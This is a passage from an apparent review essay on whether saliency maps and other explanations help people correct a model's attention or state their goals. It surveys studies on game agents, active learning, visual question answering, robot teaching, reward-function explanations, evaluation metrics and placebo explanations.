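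Gao and colleagues suspect that the highlighted areas had shrunk too far. Where the baseline already highlighted the right spot, the retrained version sometimes highlighted nothing they could recognise. They also found that overlays can match human masks more closely by a mathematical measure and still seem less reasonable to people. When they trained a rival method on human masks, the overlap between its overlays and the masks rose from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of overlays that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9 per cent to 5.9 per cent, because the colour had spread to surrounding objects.

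### Marks on a game screen

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method that lets people mark game screens while training an agent. The trainer watches a replay, presses one key for a good move and another for a bad one, and draws boxes around the objects that matter. Object-detection software suggests boxes, so the trainer often only has to remove the irrelevant ones.

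EXPAND does not compare the boxes with an overlay. It makes five copies of the screen, each with a different blur outside the boxes, and penalises the agent when the blur changes its estimates of future reward:

L_I = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a)|

Here s is the original screen, s̃ is a blurred copy, and the average runs over all copies and actions. A second term uses the key presses to train the agent to rate a "good" move at least as high as any other and a "bad" move below the best alternative. The agent also learns from the game's own reward.

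Most of the experiments used trained models to judge the moves and hand-written programs to draw the boxes, instead of human trainers. In Pong and a taxi game, EXPAND learned to play nearly optimally with about 35 per cent fewer samples than methods without boxes. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than good-or-bad feedback alone. Guan and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of penalising the mismatch between the agent's attention map and the boxes, but the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

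In the only human test, three graduate students trained an agent on a driving game. They averaged 2,026 judgements in half an hour when they also drew boxes and 2,405 when they did not, so drawing boxes took little extra time. The agent also learned faster with the boxes. The small added effort is encouraging, but three graduate students are not representative of the public.

The boxes in these experiments helped agents pursue a goal that the game's designers had already written into the reward function. Guan and colleagues suggest that EXPAND could also convey preferences that the reward leaves out, but they did not test this. In the taxi game, boxes around the taxi, the passenger and the destination do not show that the taxi should collect the passenger first, so the agent has to learn that from the reward and the key presses.

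### Seeing the model's view before giving one's own

A person who corrects an overlay has usually just seen it, and may start from the model's view instead of forming her own. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested this kind of anchoring with 36 crowdworkers. They used bar charts of a model's five most important features instead of saliency maps, but both are meant to show what mattered to the model.

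Participants helped train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The software picked the cases it was least certain about and asked them for the right answer. Twelve participants saw only the person's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw both of these and the bar chart. Each answered 20 questions from a model that had barely started learning and 20 from one that had learned more.

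| What people saw | Agreement with the early model | Agreement with the late model |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| Prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| Prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 60.0% |

The explanation's effect depended on how well people knew the task, which the researchers measured with 20 practice questions. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation helped people with good practice scores answer correctly, but made people with poor scores more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. This evidence is tentative, with twelve people per group and p-values of 0.03 for accuracy and 0.05 for wrong agreement, but it fits the experiments on overreliance. It matters for attention alignment because the people most easily anchored by the model's answers have the least knowledge for correcting it.

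Showing explanations did not improve the model's learning either. Its accuracy rose by about 12 points in the early stage, compared with about 14 when people saw only the details, a difference that was not significant. The explanations did help people judge when the model was ready, as they trusted the early version less and the later version more. Ghai and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgement before they see the explanation. Marking could follow the same order, with a person outlining the relevant region before looking at the overlay.

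### Whether human attention is the right target

Even without anchoring, alignment assumes that people know where a model should look. For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected marks of this kind from about 800 crowdworkers. The workers saw blurred photographs, each with a question such as "How many players are visible in the image?", and sharpened the parts needed to answer it. The sharpened parts contained nearly all the necessary information. Other people who saw only those parts answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0 per cent for people who saw the whole photograph.

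People still differed in what they marked. Das and colleagues ranked the cells of each map by importance and compared the rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two people's maps for the same question correlated at 0.62 on average. Maps from the question-answering models of the time correlated with human maps at only about 0.25, although the models answered around 60 per cent of the questions correctly. A map that brightened the middle of every picture correlated with human maps at 0.46. Training a model to match human marks could therefore partly teach it to favour the middle of the picture.

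The marks also depended on the instructions. Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. Workers who could see the unblurred photograph while marking produced less useful maps, from which other people answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. People also marked the same photograph differently for different questions, sharpening the floor when asked about the surface, and the player and racket when asked about the game. A human attention map records where people look for a particular purpose, so someone has to choose that purpose before using the map as a target.

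Regions that are sufficient for a prediction may not be the only useful ones. A driver might mark her eyes as the place where a drowsiness alarm should look, while the alarm relies on the tilt of her head. Penalising the alarm for using head tilt is the right correction if tilt only coincided with drowsiness in the training videos, but it removes good evidence if tilt does indicate drowsiness. The overlay looks the same in both cases, and the driver may not know which one applies.

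*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) gives some support for using correct regions as a target. Giving a question-answering model the correct regions raised its accuracy by 8.0 per cent, while giving it random regions lowered accuracy by 7.4 per cent. The paper also found that right answers sometimes came with wrong attention, and wrong answers with reasonable attention.

A simple control, however, raised doubts about why retraining on human marks helps. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) took two methods that had improved question answering by training on human-based marks and gave them random regions instead. The results were similar, even when the random regions changed in every round of training, so the earlier gains were no evidence that the models had learned from where people looked. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*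 (2024) argues that such experiments were an unfair test because the data were poor. In one common way of preparing the marks, more than half of the objects labelled relevant to a question were irrelevant. If so, the value of good marks for these models remained untested.

Results for text are no better. In *REFER* (2023), a model performed worse on its task as the share of training texts with human highlights increased. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) used words that people had marked to train models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. How closely a model's explanations matched the human marks did not predict how well it did on reviews from new sources.

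Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tried a newer type of model and a different source of marks. The model was a vision transformer, which works on patches of an image instead of words. The target was a map of where people looked when they explored photographs freely, recorded through mouse movements instead of eye-tracking. The loss was

L = L_distill + λ · L_KL

L_KL measures the difference between the human map and the model's attention rollout. L_distill measures how far the model's final internal summary of the image has moved from the original model's, and λ was 1. Knights retrained only the attention layers. A control model received the same human maps, each paired with the wrong photograph.

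The retrained model's maps matched human maps more closely than the original's or the control's did, so it had learned something specific to each image. It also shifted towards small objects, which people tend to focus on, whereas the original had favoured large ones. The changes were modest. On a measure of how concentrated attention is, retraining closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and people. Accuracy stayed the same on standard, distorted and unusual photographs.

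Knights concludes that human-like attention does not reduce accuracy and makes the model easier to interpret. The unchanged accuracy is not very surprising, because L_distill explicitly held in place the summary from which the model takes its answer. It also shows that the new maps did not measurably improve the model's performance on the task. Viewers may find the maps more natural, but that could also make the model's errors more convincing.

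The same procedure reduced an older convolutional network's accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent and made its maps less human-like. Knights attributes this to the network's lack of separate attention layers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues aligned a network of the same type without losing accuracy. Their marks were made in answer to a specific question about each image, whereas people viewing freely are given no question. This difference may matter as much as the network's design.

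The transformer's maps improved most on photographs where people disagreed about where to look. Knights suggests that this was because they had more room for improvement. But a map that pools several viewers' attention is a doubtful target for these photographs, because it may describe a compromise that none of the viewers would have chosen.

### What a mark can express

A mark divides the input into parts the model should use and parts it should ignore. In the invented game where keys lie beside red doors, this division can be what a player needs if her wish concerns a place on the screen.

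| The player's wish | What a mark can convey |
|---|---|
| Go by the key, not the door | All of it: mark the key and leave out the door |
| Go by the door's shape, not its colour | Nothing, because both are in the same place |
| Avoid enemies instead of attacking them | Only that enemies matter |
| Collect keys, but safety comes first | Only that keys and enemies matter, not which comes first |
| Be fun to play against | Nothing, because fun has no place on the screen |

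In Ghai and colleagues' study, people's corrections often went beyond dividing features into those the model should use and those it should ignore. Participants who saw the bar charts could write down what was wrong with them, and 142 of their comments contained usable feedback. In 81 of these, participants wanted to change how much a feature counted, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". They ranked or compared features in another 12, and in 10 they asked the model to consider features together, for instance by giving working hours less weight in farming. They asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse the direction of its effect in only 28, and marks could not have expressed the reversals. Marks could therefore have expressed at most a fifth of the usable comments. The bars may have prompted people to think about amounts, so another display might have led to a different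 mix of comments.

The charts broadened what people commented on. Participants wrote mostly about a person's job without the charts, but noticed other features when they had them, and some objected to the influence of gender. Only one participant asked for a feature that the chart did not show.

A mark also doesn't show why the person made it. Gao and colleagues mention an emotion classifier given an image of an athlete who is winning a medal but has a neutral face. Someone who wants to know how she feels should mark the medal ceremony, while someone who wants to know what her face expresses should mark only the face. Both marks are right for their purposes, but a model trained on a mixture of them would receive contradictory corrections. The person has to convey the purpose to the developers some other way, such as through an explicit instruction, or through demonstrations and comparisons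 that show what they prefer.

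## Stating goals in words, choices or demonstrations

A mark on an image can only show which parts should or shouldn't count. People can express much more in words, by choosing between alternatives, or by demonstrating what they want. An explanation might help them do so, because reacting to a system is often easier than describing an ideal one from scratch.

The evidence on whether overlays help non-specialists state an AI system's goals is only indirect. The closest studies used printed transparencies, spoken answers, sentences and videos. None compared people who stated their wishes with a saliency map to people who did so without one.

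### Discovering, formulating and being steered

An explanation can change what people ask for in three ways, one of which is by helping them discover a wish. Suppose a driver sees an overlay for her drowsiness alarm that highlights her passenger's face as well as her own. She had never thought about passengers, but now realises that the alarm should ignore them.

Another driver has long been annoyed that the alarm sounds when he squints into the sun, but he has only told the manufacturer that it is "too sensitive". When the overlay highlights his narrowed eyes, he can say that the alarm should allow for bright light. The overlay has helped him state a wish he already had in a form that an engineer can use.

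A third driver sees her mouth highlighted and asks for better yawn detection. The overlay shaped her request, and she would have asked for something about her hands if it had highlighted those instead.

Discovering a goal and being steered toward one look the same in a transcript, because in both cases the person asks for something she had not mentioned before. In Ghai and colleagues' study, for example, bar charts broadened people's comments, but the charts may have revealed something people cared about or only given them a list to comment on.

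Giving every participant the same goal makes it easier to study whether an explanation helps people formulate a wish, because researchers can measure how well a system learns that goal from them. However, these participants have no wish of their own to discover.

### Transparencies on a map of research projects

In co-design, future users help design a system. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization of Machine Learning*, describe a co-design workshop with overlays that people could pick up and move. A natural history institution wanted its departments to cooperate more, so the researchers built software that groups research projects by the similarity of their descriptions and shows the groups on a map. Staff who saw the first version took the groups as facts about the institution instead of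 suggestions.

Six employees from areas such as research, exhibition design and science communication then attended a three-hour workshop. Working in pairs, they received a card with 81 numbered projects and four transparencies to lay over it.

| Transparency | What it showed | What staff did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Project words | The five words that most influenced each project's position | Compared them with words they had highlighted themselves, mostly to finish the task |
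| Group words | The most influential words for each group | Checked whether a project fitted its group |
| Group regions | A coloured area around each group | Looked for a hierarchy among the groups |
| Uncertainty | A grey relief showing how well each project fitted its group | Discussed where the software was unsure |

The two layers of words showed what had mattered to the software, although these were not saliency maps. One participant objected that "zoology" appeared in two groups, because it was too large a topic at the institution. This is close to a wish about how the software should group projects. But zoology is also a department there, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that staff confused words in the data with department names. A designer who simply acted on the objection might be changing the software in response to a misreading of the map.

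The uncertainty layer led to more critical discussion. One participant pointed to a gap between two groups where "the machine doesn't know where to go". Two of the three pairs also concluded that the projects with the best fit were the leading ones in their group, although the layer did not show this.

Later in the workshop, the pairs used clay, string and pins to build their own models of research at the institution. One pair decided in ten seconds to rebuild the organisational chart. Another included museum visitors and outside partners, and the third separated past, current and future topics. From these models, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that their plan to colour projects by department might discourage staff from looking beyond departments. They also proposed adding shared resources such as collections to the map.

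The most useful guidance for the design therefore came when staff made something themselves. The transparencies may have prepared them for this, but every pair used them, so there is no comparison to show what difference the transparencies made. The analysis also covered how people interpreted the map, not whether they became better at saying what they wanted. The zoology remark could be an example of discovery, formulation or steering, and the workshop provided no way to tell which.

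### What people ask before they accept a system

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people want to know about AI systems that may affect them. They let 24 people with little or no experience of AI question a system before voting on whether to adopt it. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, which Austria's public employment service developed but never used. The other half considered a wristband that detects older people's falls and records their sleep, movement and eating. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, so many could easily imagine being affected.

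Each participant had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, which a researcher answered aloud. For the second, participants also received a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

| Subject | Number of questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | Why does the institution want this system? |
| Use | 89 | How would it change the conversation between counsellor and job-seeker? |
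| Data | 43 | Where do the training data come from? |
| Technical details | 187 | Which features does the system consider? |

An overlay could help with some of the technical questions. Thirty-one were about the features the system uses, and participants asked most of these before they saw the list, so people without technical training sometimes want the kind of information attribution methods provide. But 28 of the 31 concerned the employment algorithm. People who considered the wristband were more interested in what it could do and how to use it, such as whether they could wear it in the shower.

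An overlay could answer almost none of the 158 questions about context and use, because the answers are not in the system's input. Eighteen of the questions were about the intention behind introducing the system, and others were about costs, responsibility and what someone could do about a wrong result.

Participants asked most of their questions about data, and many about technical details, only after they received the list of questions. They found the list very useful because it raised points they had not considered, which suggests that it helped them discover new questions. But they also took many questions from it word for word. One participant read out a question about the data the system "was trained on" and then said they did not understand "trained". Someone who saw only a record of the questions would probably overestimate this person's interest in training data.

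People always received the list in the second period, after they had asked whatever first came to mind, and no group continued without it. The study therefore cannot separate the list's influence from the effect of having more time. The results are still a reason for designers to be cautious, because a colourful overlay may direct attention at least as strongly as a printed list.

Some answers helped people state an objection. An employment counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm. The researcher explained that it showed how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived, and the counsellor called this discriminatory. The counsellor probably opposed discrimination already and now had something specific to object to. An overlay might have highlighted the same feature, but the researcher had to tell the counsellor that it stood in for place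 of residence.

Another counsellor missed information on whether a job-seeker could stay in the same line of work or needed a new career. No overlay could have shown this, because the system did not consider it.

After receiving the answers, people who considered the employment algorithm changed their opinions about its risks and benefits a lot, but in different ways. Five voted for it, six voted against it, and one did not vote. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it. Across both groups, nine people became more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well.

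A few participants tried to adopt someone else's opinion. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues had prepared answers that would not convey an opinion, but a company explaining its own product has less reason to be so careful.

### Demonstrating a wish to a robot

Robotics researchers have studied more directly whether an explanation helps people convey a goal. In *learning from demonstrations*, a person shows a robot how to do a task, and software infers a reward function that would make this behaviour a good choice.

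Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, examine a common difficulty with this method. Someone guides a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at very different distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a path τ as

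P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she gave it while demonstrating. Only the product θᵢβᵢ affects the path. Caring a lot but giving little attention (θ = 2, β = 0.1) yields the same product, 0.2, as caring little but giving full attention (θ = 0.2, β = 1). An observer cannot distinguish these cases by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

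The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person that it is uncertain about them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. To test whether this helps, Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm in three ways:

- without guidance
- after watching the robot move as it currently thought best
- after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about

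Every participant tried all three and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot needed to learn about distance from a person in one task and from a laptop in the other. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much better or worse the learned reward function became at picking good paths.

| What participants received | Change in the quality of the chosen paths |
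|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's own attempt | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was small, at about 2 per cent of the difference between the worst and best paths in the test set.

The gain also depended on how the software weighted the demonstrations. Only when the robot had named the laptop did the software treat the new demonstrations as mainly about the laptop and give less weight to what they implied about other features. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, the result for naming the feature fell to −0.017, practically the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer statistically significant (p ≥ 0.183).

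The explanation was therefore useful mainly because it gave the software context for interpreting the response. In conversation, "further to the left" is much easier to understand after someone has asked where to put the lamp. An overlay could establish a shared subject in the same way, but only if the software recorded what it had highlighted and used that record to interpret the person's answer.

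The explanation changed how people behaved. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature it had trouble with. But the average distance from the named object was nearly the same in all three conditions. For the laptop, it was 0.380 with the explanation and 0.378 without guidance, on the study's scale. Participants also became less consistent about the goals the robot had not named, such as keeping the cup upright.

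Participants also disagreed more about the named feature. In the laptop task, the spread between their average distances from the laptop rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues think some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others tried to stay as far away as possible. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name. Highlighting the laptop would not remove this ambiguity, because a highlight doesn't indicate a distance or direction.

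The researchers told participants all four goals beforehand and repeated them before each condition, so the experiment can test whether an explanation helps people convey a wish, but not whether it helps them discover one. Participants became less careful about other goals, which can show that the explanation steered their attention, but not that it changed what they wanted. Participants rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so people who have never handled a robot might respond differently.

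The robot also always named a feature that mattered. In their simulations, Merker and colleagues assumed that people asked about an irrelevant object would repeat their earlier behaviour. A person who is easily steered might instead start keeping the cup away from an apple because the robot had mentioned it, and the robot would learn a preference she never had. The full method tries to avoid this by having a language model judge which features a typical person would consider necessary and asking only about those. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot may never ask about a person's unusual preference.

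When teaching the robot, five participants preferred to hear the feature's name, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred seeing the attempt found it easier to correct a specific path than to respond to a description of what the robot did not understand.

### Choosing between two paths

Choosing between two options takes less physical effort than moving a robot arm. In a second experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu showed 12 people pairs of simulated videos of a robot carrying a mug across a table. Participants chose the path they preferred in each pair, and the robot used their answers to update its reward function and select the next pair.

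The experiment tested two aids. One was an *informed prior*, a starting belief that keeps what the robot has learned about well-demonstrated features but treats poorly demonstrated ones as unknown. The robot's questions are then mostly about the unknown features. The other aid was a one-sentence request to focus on the uncertain feature, identified by name. Every participant answered 20 questions with neither aid, 20 with each aid alone, and 20 with both.

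Both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward function (p < 0.001 for each), and together they improved it more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). The two aids did about equally well on their own. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the overall workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

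These results are more favourable to explanations than those of the first experiment, but they leave a similar doubt. According to the method, the robot assumes that a person who has heard the explanation ignores every feature except the named one. It models her probability of choosing path A over path B as

P(A) = exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(A)) + exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(B))]

where wᵢ is how much she cares about feature i and βᵢ is zero for every feature the robot did not name. The explanation can therefore improve learning by focusing people's attention, by changing how the software interprets their answers, or both. The experiment did not test these separately.

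The assumption can also mislead the robot. Suppose path A scores 3 for distance from the laptop and 1 for keeping the mug upright, path B scores 1 and 4, and a participant gives both features a weight of 1. B's total is 5 and A's is 4, so she chooses B about 73 per cent of the time. If she considered only the laptop, she would choose B only 12 per cent of the time. If the robot asks about the laptop and she chooses B after considering both features, the robot will assume she considered only the laptop and take her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind the mug passing close to it.

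Some participants did want to weigh several features. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them. Simulations suggest that a narrow focus can eventually reduce performance even when people follow the instruction perfectly. With one uncertain feature, an informed prior and explanations, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

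The explanation did not significantly improve participants' ratings of how well they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113), and their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. But the scale was a weak measure of expression. Participants rated whether the questions covered important parts of the task and whether some were wasted on things that did not matter. They could find the questions relevant and still feel unable to say what they wanted.

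As in the first experiment, the researchers assigned the goals. They also used simulated demonstrations so that the robot began with the same belief for everyone. This made the comparison fairer, but no participant was clarifying something she had tried to teach the robot herself. The experiment can detect whether explanations help people convey a given goal through choices, but not whether they help people discover what they want. It also could not reveal whether an explanation led people to adopt a new wish, because the robot named only features that were already among their assigned goals.

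### Checking what the system has learned

After people have demonstrated or chosen what they want, they may need to check whether the system has understood. For example, someone who learns that a robot's goal includes avoiding a laptop but not her hands can ask it to stay away from both. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes this as two-way communication, in which the robot learns from the person and shows her what it has learned so far.

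Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of a reward function into two families. One describes the features and their weights, in full, as a selection, or combined into broader concepts. The other shows behaviour through whole paths, selected important moments, or the contribution of each part of the reward to an action, as reward bars do. Saliency maps are not among these types. Descriptions are more direct, but a person may not be able to work out from a list of weights how the robot will move. Sanneman and Shah therefore expected descriptions to work better for simple tasks and demonstrations for complicated ones.

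They proposed four ways to test whether people understand a robot's reward function:

- describing in their own words how the robot makes decisions
- picking the relevant features from a list and weighting them
- choosing the path that the robot would rate highest
- demonstrating the best path according to the robot's reward function

Answers given in words or choices are scored by their overlap with the truth. Suppose the robot's goal depends on the laptop and the tilt of the cup, and the laptop counts more. The true answer then has three facts, one for each feature and one for the comparison between them. If a person answers that the goal depends on the laptop and the cup's height above the table, and that the laptop counts more, the two answers share only the laptop out of five different facts, so she scores 1/5 = 0.2. A demonstration is scored by its reward as a fraction of the best possible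 reward, so a path that earns 8 when the best earns 10 scores 0.8.

The 2021 paper sets out an experiment with these tests but reports no results. The tests measure only whether a person understands what the robot has learned, and someone could score perfectly and still be unable to say what is missing. But for the driver who already knows what he wants, that understanding could be what he needs to formulate a correction.

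Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing people two short paths that start from the same situation, along with the average reward the learned function gives each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. A viewer can guess that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and more pairs could help her find out which.

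Software searches for pairs of paths that are likely to be informative. It gives priority to short paths that are similar to each other but receive clearly different rewards, and to realistic behaviour, important moments and pairs that differ from those already shown. These criteria make it easier to see why the rewards differ, but they also determine which parts of the reward function a person can consider.

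The format closely resembles the choices in the second robot experiment, except that the viewer sees the system's scores instead of making her own choice. If she first chose the path she preferred and then saw the scores, a disagreement would show that the system had misunderstood her or that she had overlooked something. Ghai and colleagues proposed this order for explanations in general. It would also reduce the risk that the scores steer her.

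Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simple simulated world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They trained a neural network to predict rewards from the pairs, rather than asking people to interpret them. The network's predictions for new paths moved closer to the learned reward function but did not match it perfectly. This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function. The experiment did not test whether people could extract that information. It also could not test whether people would use it to say what they want, since the neural network had no wishes to compare with the scores.

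## How to test whether an overlay is useful

Many tests of overlays, including Wehner and colleagues' test of their pairs of paths, never ask people to use the explanation. Researchers may compute an automated score from the overlay and the model, ask people to rate the overlay, or give people a task and record how well they do it. Only a task shows whether an overlay lets people do something they could not do without it. Tasks also take the most time and money, so many developers rely on scores and ratings.

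### Scores, ratings and tasks

*Deletion* is a common automated score. Software blacks out an image's pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the model's probability for its label. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the first tenth of the pixels, the map has probably found pixels that matter. The score favours methods that compute their maps by blacking out pixels, since both use the same substitute for a missing pixel.

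The *pointing game* checks whether the brightest point of a map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The test assumes that the model uses the object. A faithful map of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow would fail it.

Researchers can avoid that assumption by building a dataset in which they know which words the model must use. One experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model trained on these reviews was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet only 8.6 per cent of its attention fell on them, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. This test can reveal an unfaithful overlay without any viewers, but an overlay that passed could still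 confuse people.

In self-ratings, people say how much they agree with statements about an explanation. Kares and colleagues measured satisfaction with eight such statements, including "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier", and used others to measure trust.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned people's accuracy at forward prediction into a single number. The usefulness of a method after people have studied K examples is

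Utility-K = accuracy of people who studied with maps / accuracy of people who studied without maps

In the wolf and husky task, people who had studied 15 examples with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had studied 15 examples without maps. The utility is the ratio of the two, 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. A value of 1 would mean that the maps made no difference.

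### How far the measures disagree

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 crowdworkers and compared six attribution methods on three tasks. They found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one, between utility and deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, although they had expected more faithful maps to be more useful. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The ranking also depended on the task. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for wolves and huskies (utility 1.06) and among the most useful for telling two kinds of leaf apart (1.13). With only six methods per task, the relation is uncertain, but the results don't support using deletion scores in place of a test with people.

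The visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions predicted utility better. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, which fits the maps' failure on the two species of fox.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. They similarly found that scores comparing a map with a box around the object, namely the pointing game and two measures of overlap, correlated poorly with people's accuracy. This may be partly because they computed the scores only for images that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas people also had to judge its mistakes.

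Kares and colleagues later applied all three kinds of measure to the same maps. Guided Backprop did best on four of seven automated scores, although people had done best with Grad-CAM and rated all three map types about the same. Even scores for the same property ranked different methods first. Guided Backprop was best on deletion, while Grad-CAM was best on *insertion*, which restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image and measures how quickly the model's probability rises.

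The study also tested whether people did better on image classes whose maps had better scores. For two of the three map types, people estimated accuracy better on classes with better deletion scores, but for several other scores they did better when the scores were worse. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people estimated accuracy better when the maps were less stable under small changes to the image. These results are hard to interpret because the study had only 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, such as how familiar the objects were.

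Ratings can mislead in a similar way. Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. Participants rated videos (3.56) and descriptions of the next action (3.50) about equally, but identified the goal almost twice as often with videos. They rated saliency maps higher than charts of expected rewards (3.23 against 3.01) but identified the goal less often with the maps. Müller cites an earlier experiment in which the better of two explanation methods depended on whether researchers measured opinions or performance.

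Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. But they are evidence about acceptance, and recent work on new methods uses them to support broader claims. Bhusal and colleagues supported their smoothed maps with automated scores and with 65 people's ratings of how sufficient and trustworthy the maps were. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) presents maps that also name concepts such as "yellow beak", and bases its main claims on benchmarks for faithfulness, overlap with objects and concept quality. These results can justify testing a method with people, but we cannot use them to predict the outcome.

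### Explanations without content

An explanation may change people's behaviour regardless of its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues took this idea from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go first at a library's copy machine. For a small request, 60 per cent of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94 per cent when they heard "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent when they heard "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

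Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same with an app that recommended meals, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in information technology used the app to plan a diet for an imagined mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The other ten saw *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, such as "because the algorithm takes them into account".

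| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People who chose the recommended salad, which the mother dislikes | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On most of the trust questions, the groups given placebic and real explanations had the same median, which was usually higher than that of the group without explanations. The study is too small to be conclusive. If explanations had no effect on the choice of salad, all four people who chose it in the first two groups would still be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The placebic text also had a little content, since it said the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother.

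Other experiments had different results. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that neither real nor random explanations raised people's stated trust, and that adding an explanation to a highly accurate classifier lowered it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. The effect of explanations on trust therefore depends on the setting, so researchers have to measure it in each new study.

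*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment with such a control. People used numerical explanations to judge how large a model's error was. Some also read a language model's text about the case, and others read a text about a different case.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Text about this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Text about another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

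Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence was significantly higher with the right text than with none, and the wrong text had nearly the same effect (p = 0.051). Without the wrong text for comparison, one might have attributed the extra confidence to the right text's content. However, *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that people learning chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones.

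### Making a placebo map

A *placebo map* is an overlay that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Colin and colleagues used maps of the parts of an image that naturally draw people's attention, computed from the image alone. If the real explanation maps had helped only by making people look harder, the placebo maps should have helped too. Their utility was 0.95 for wolves and huskies, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for the two foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small and the leaf result points the other way. There is stronger evidence that Grad-CAM's utility of 1.34 for wolves and huskies did not come from extra attention alone.

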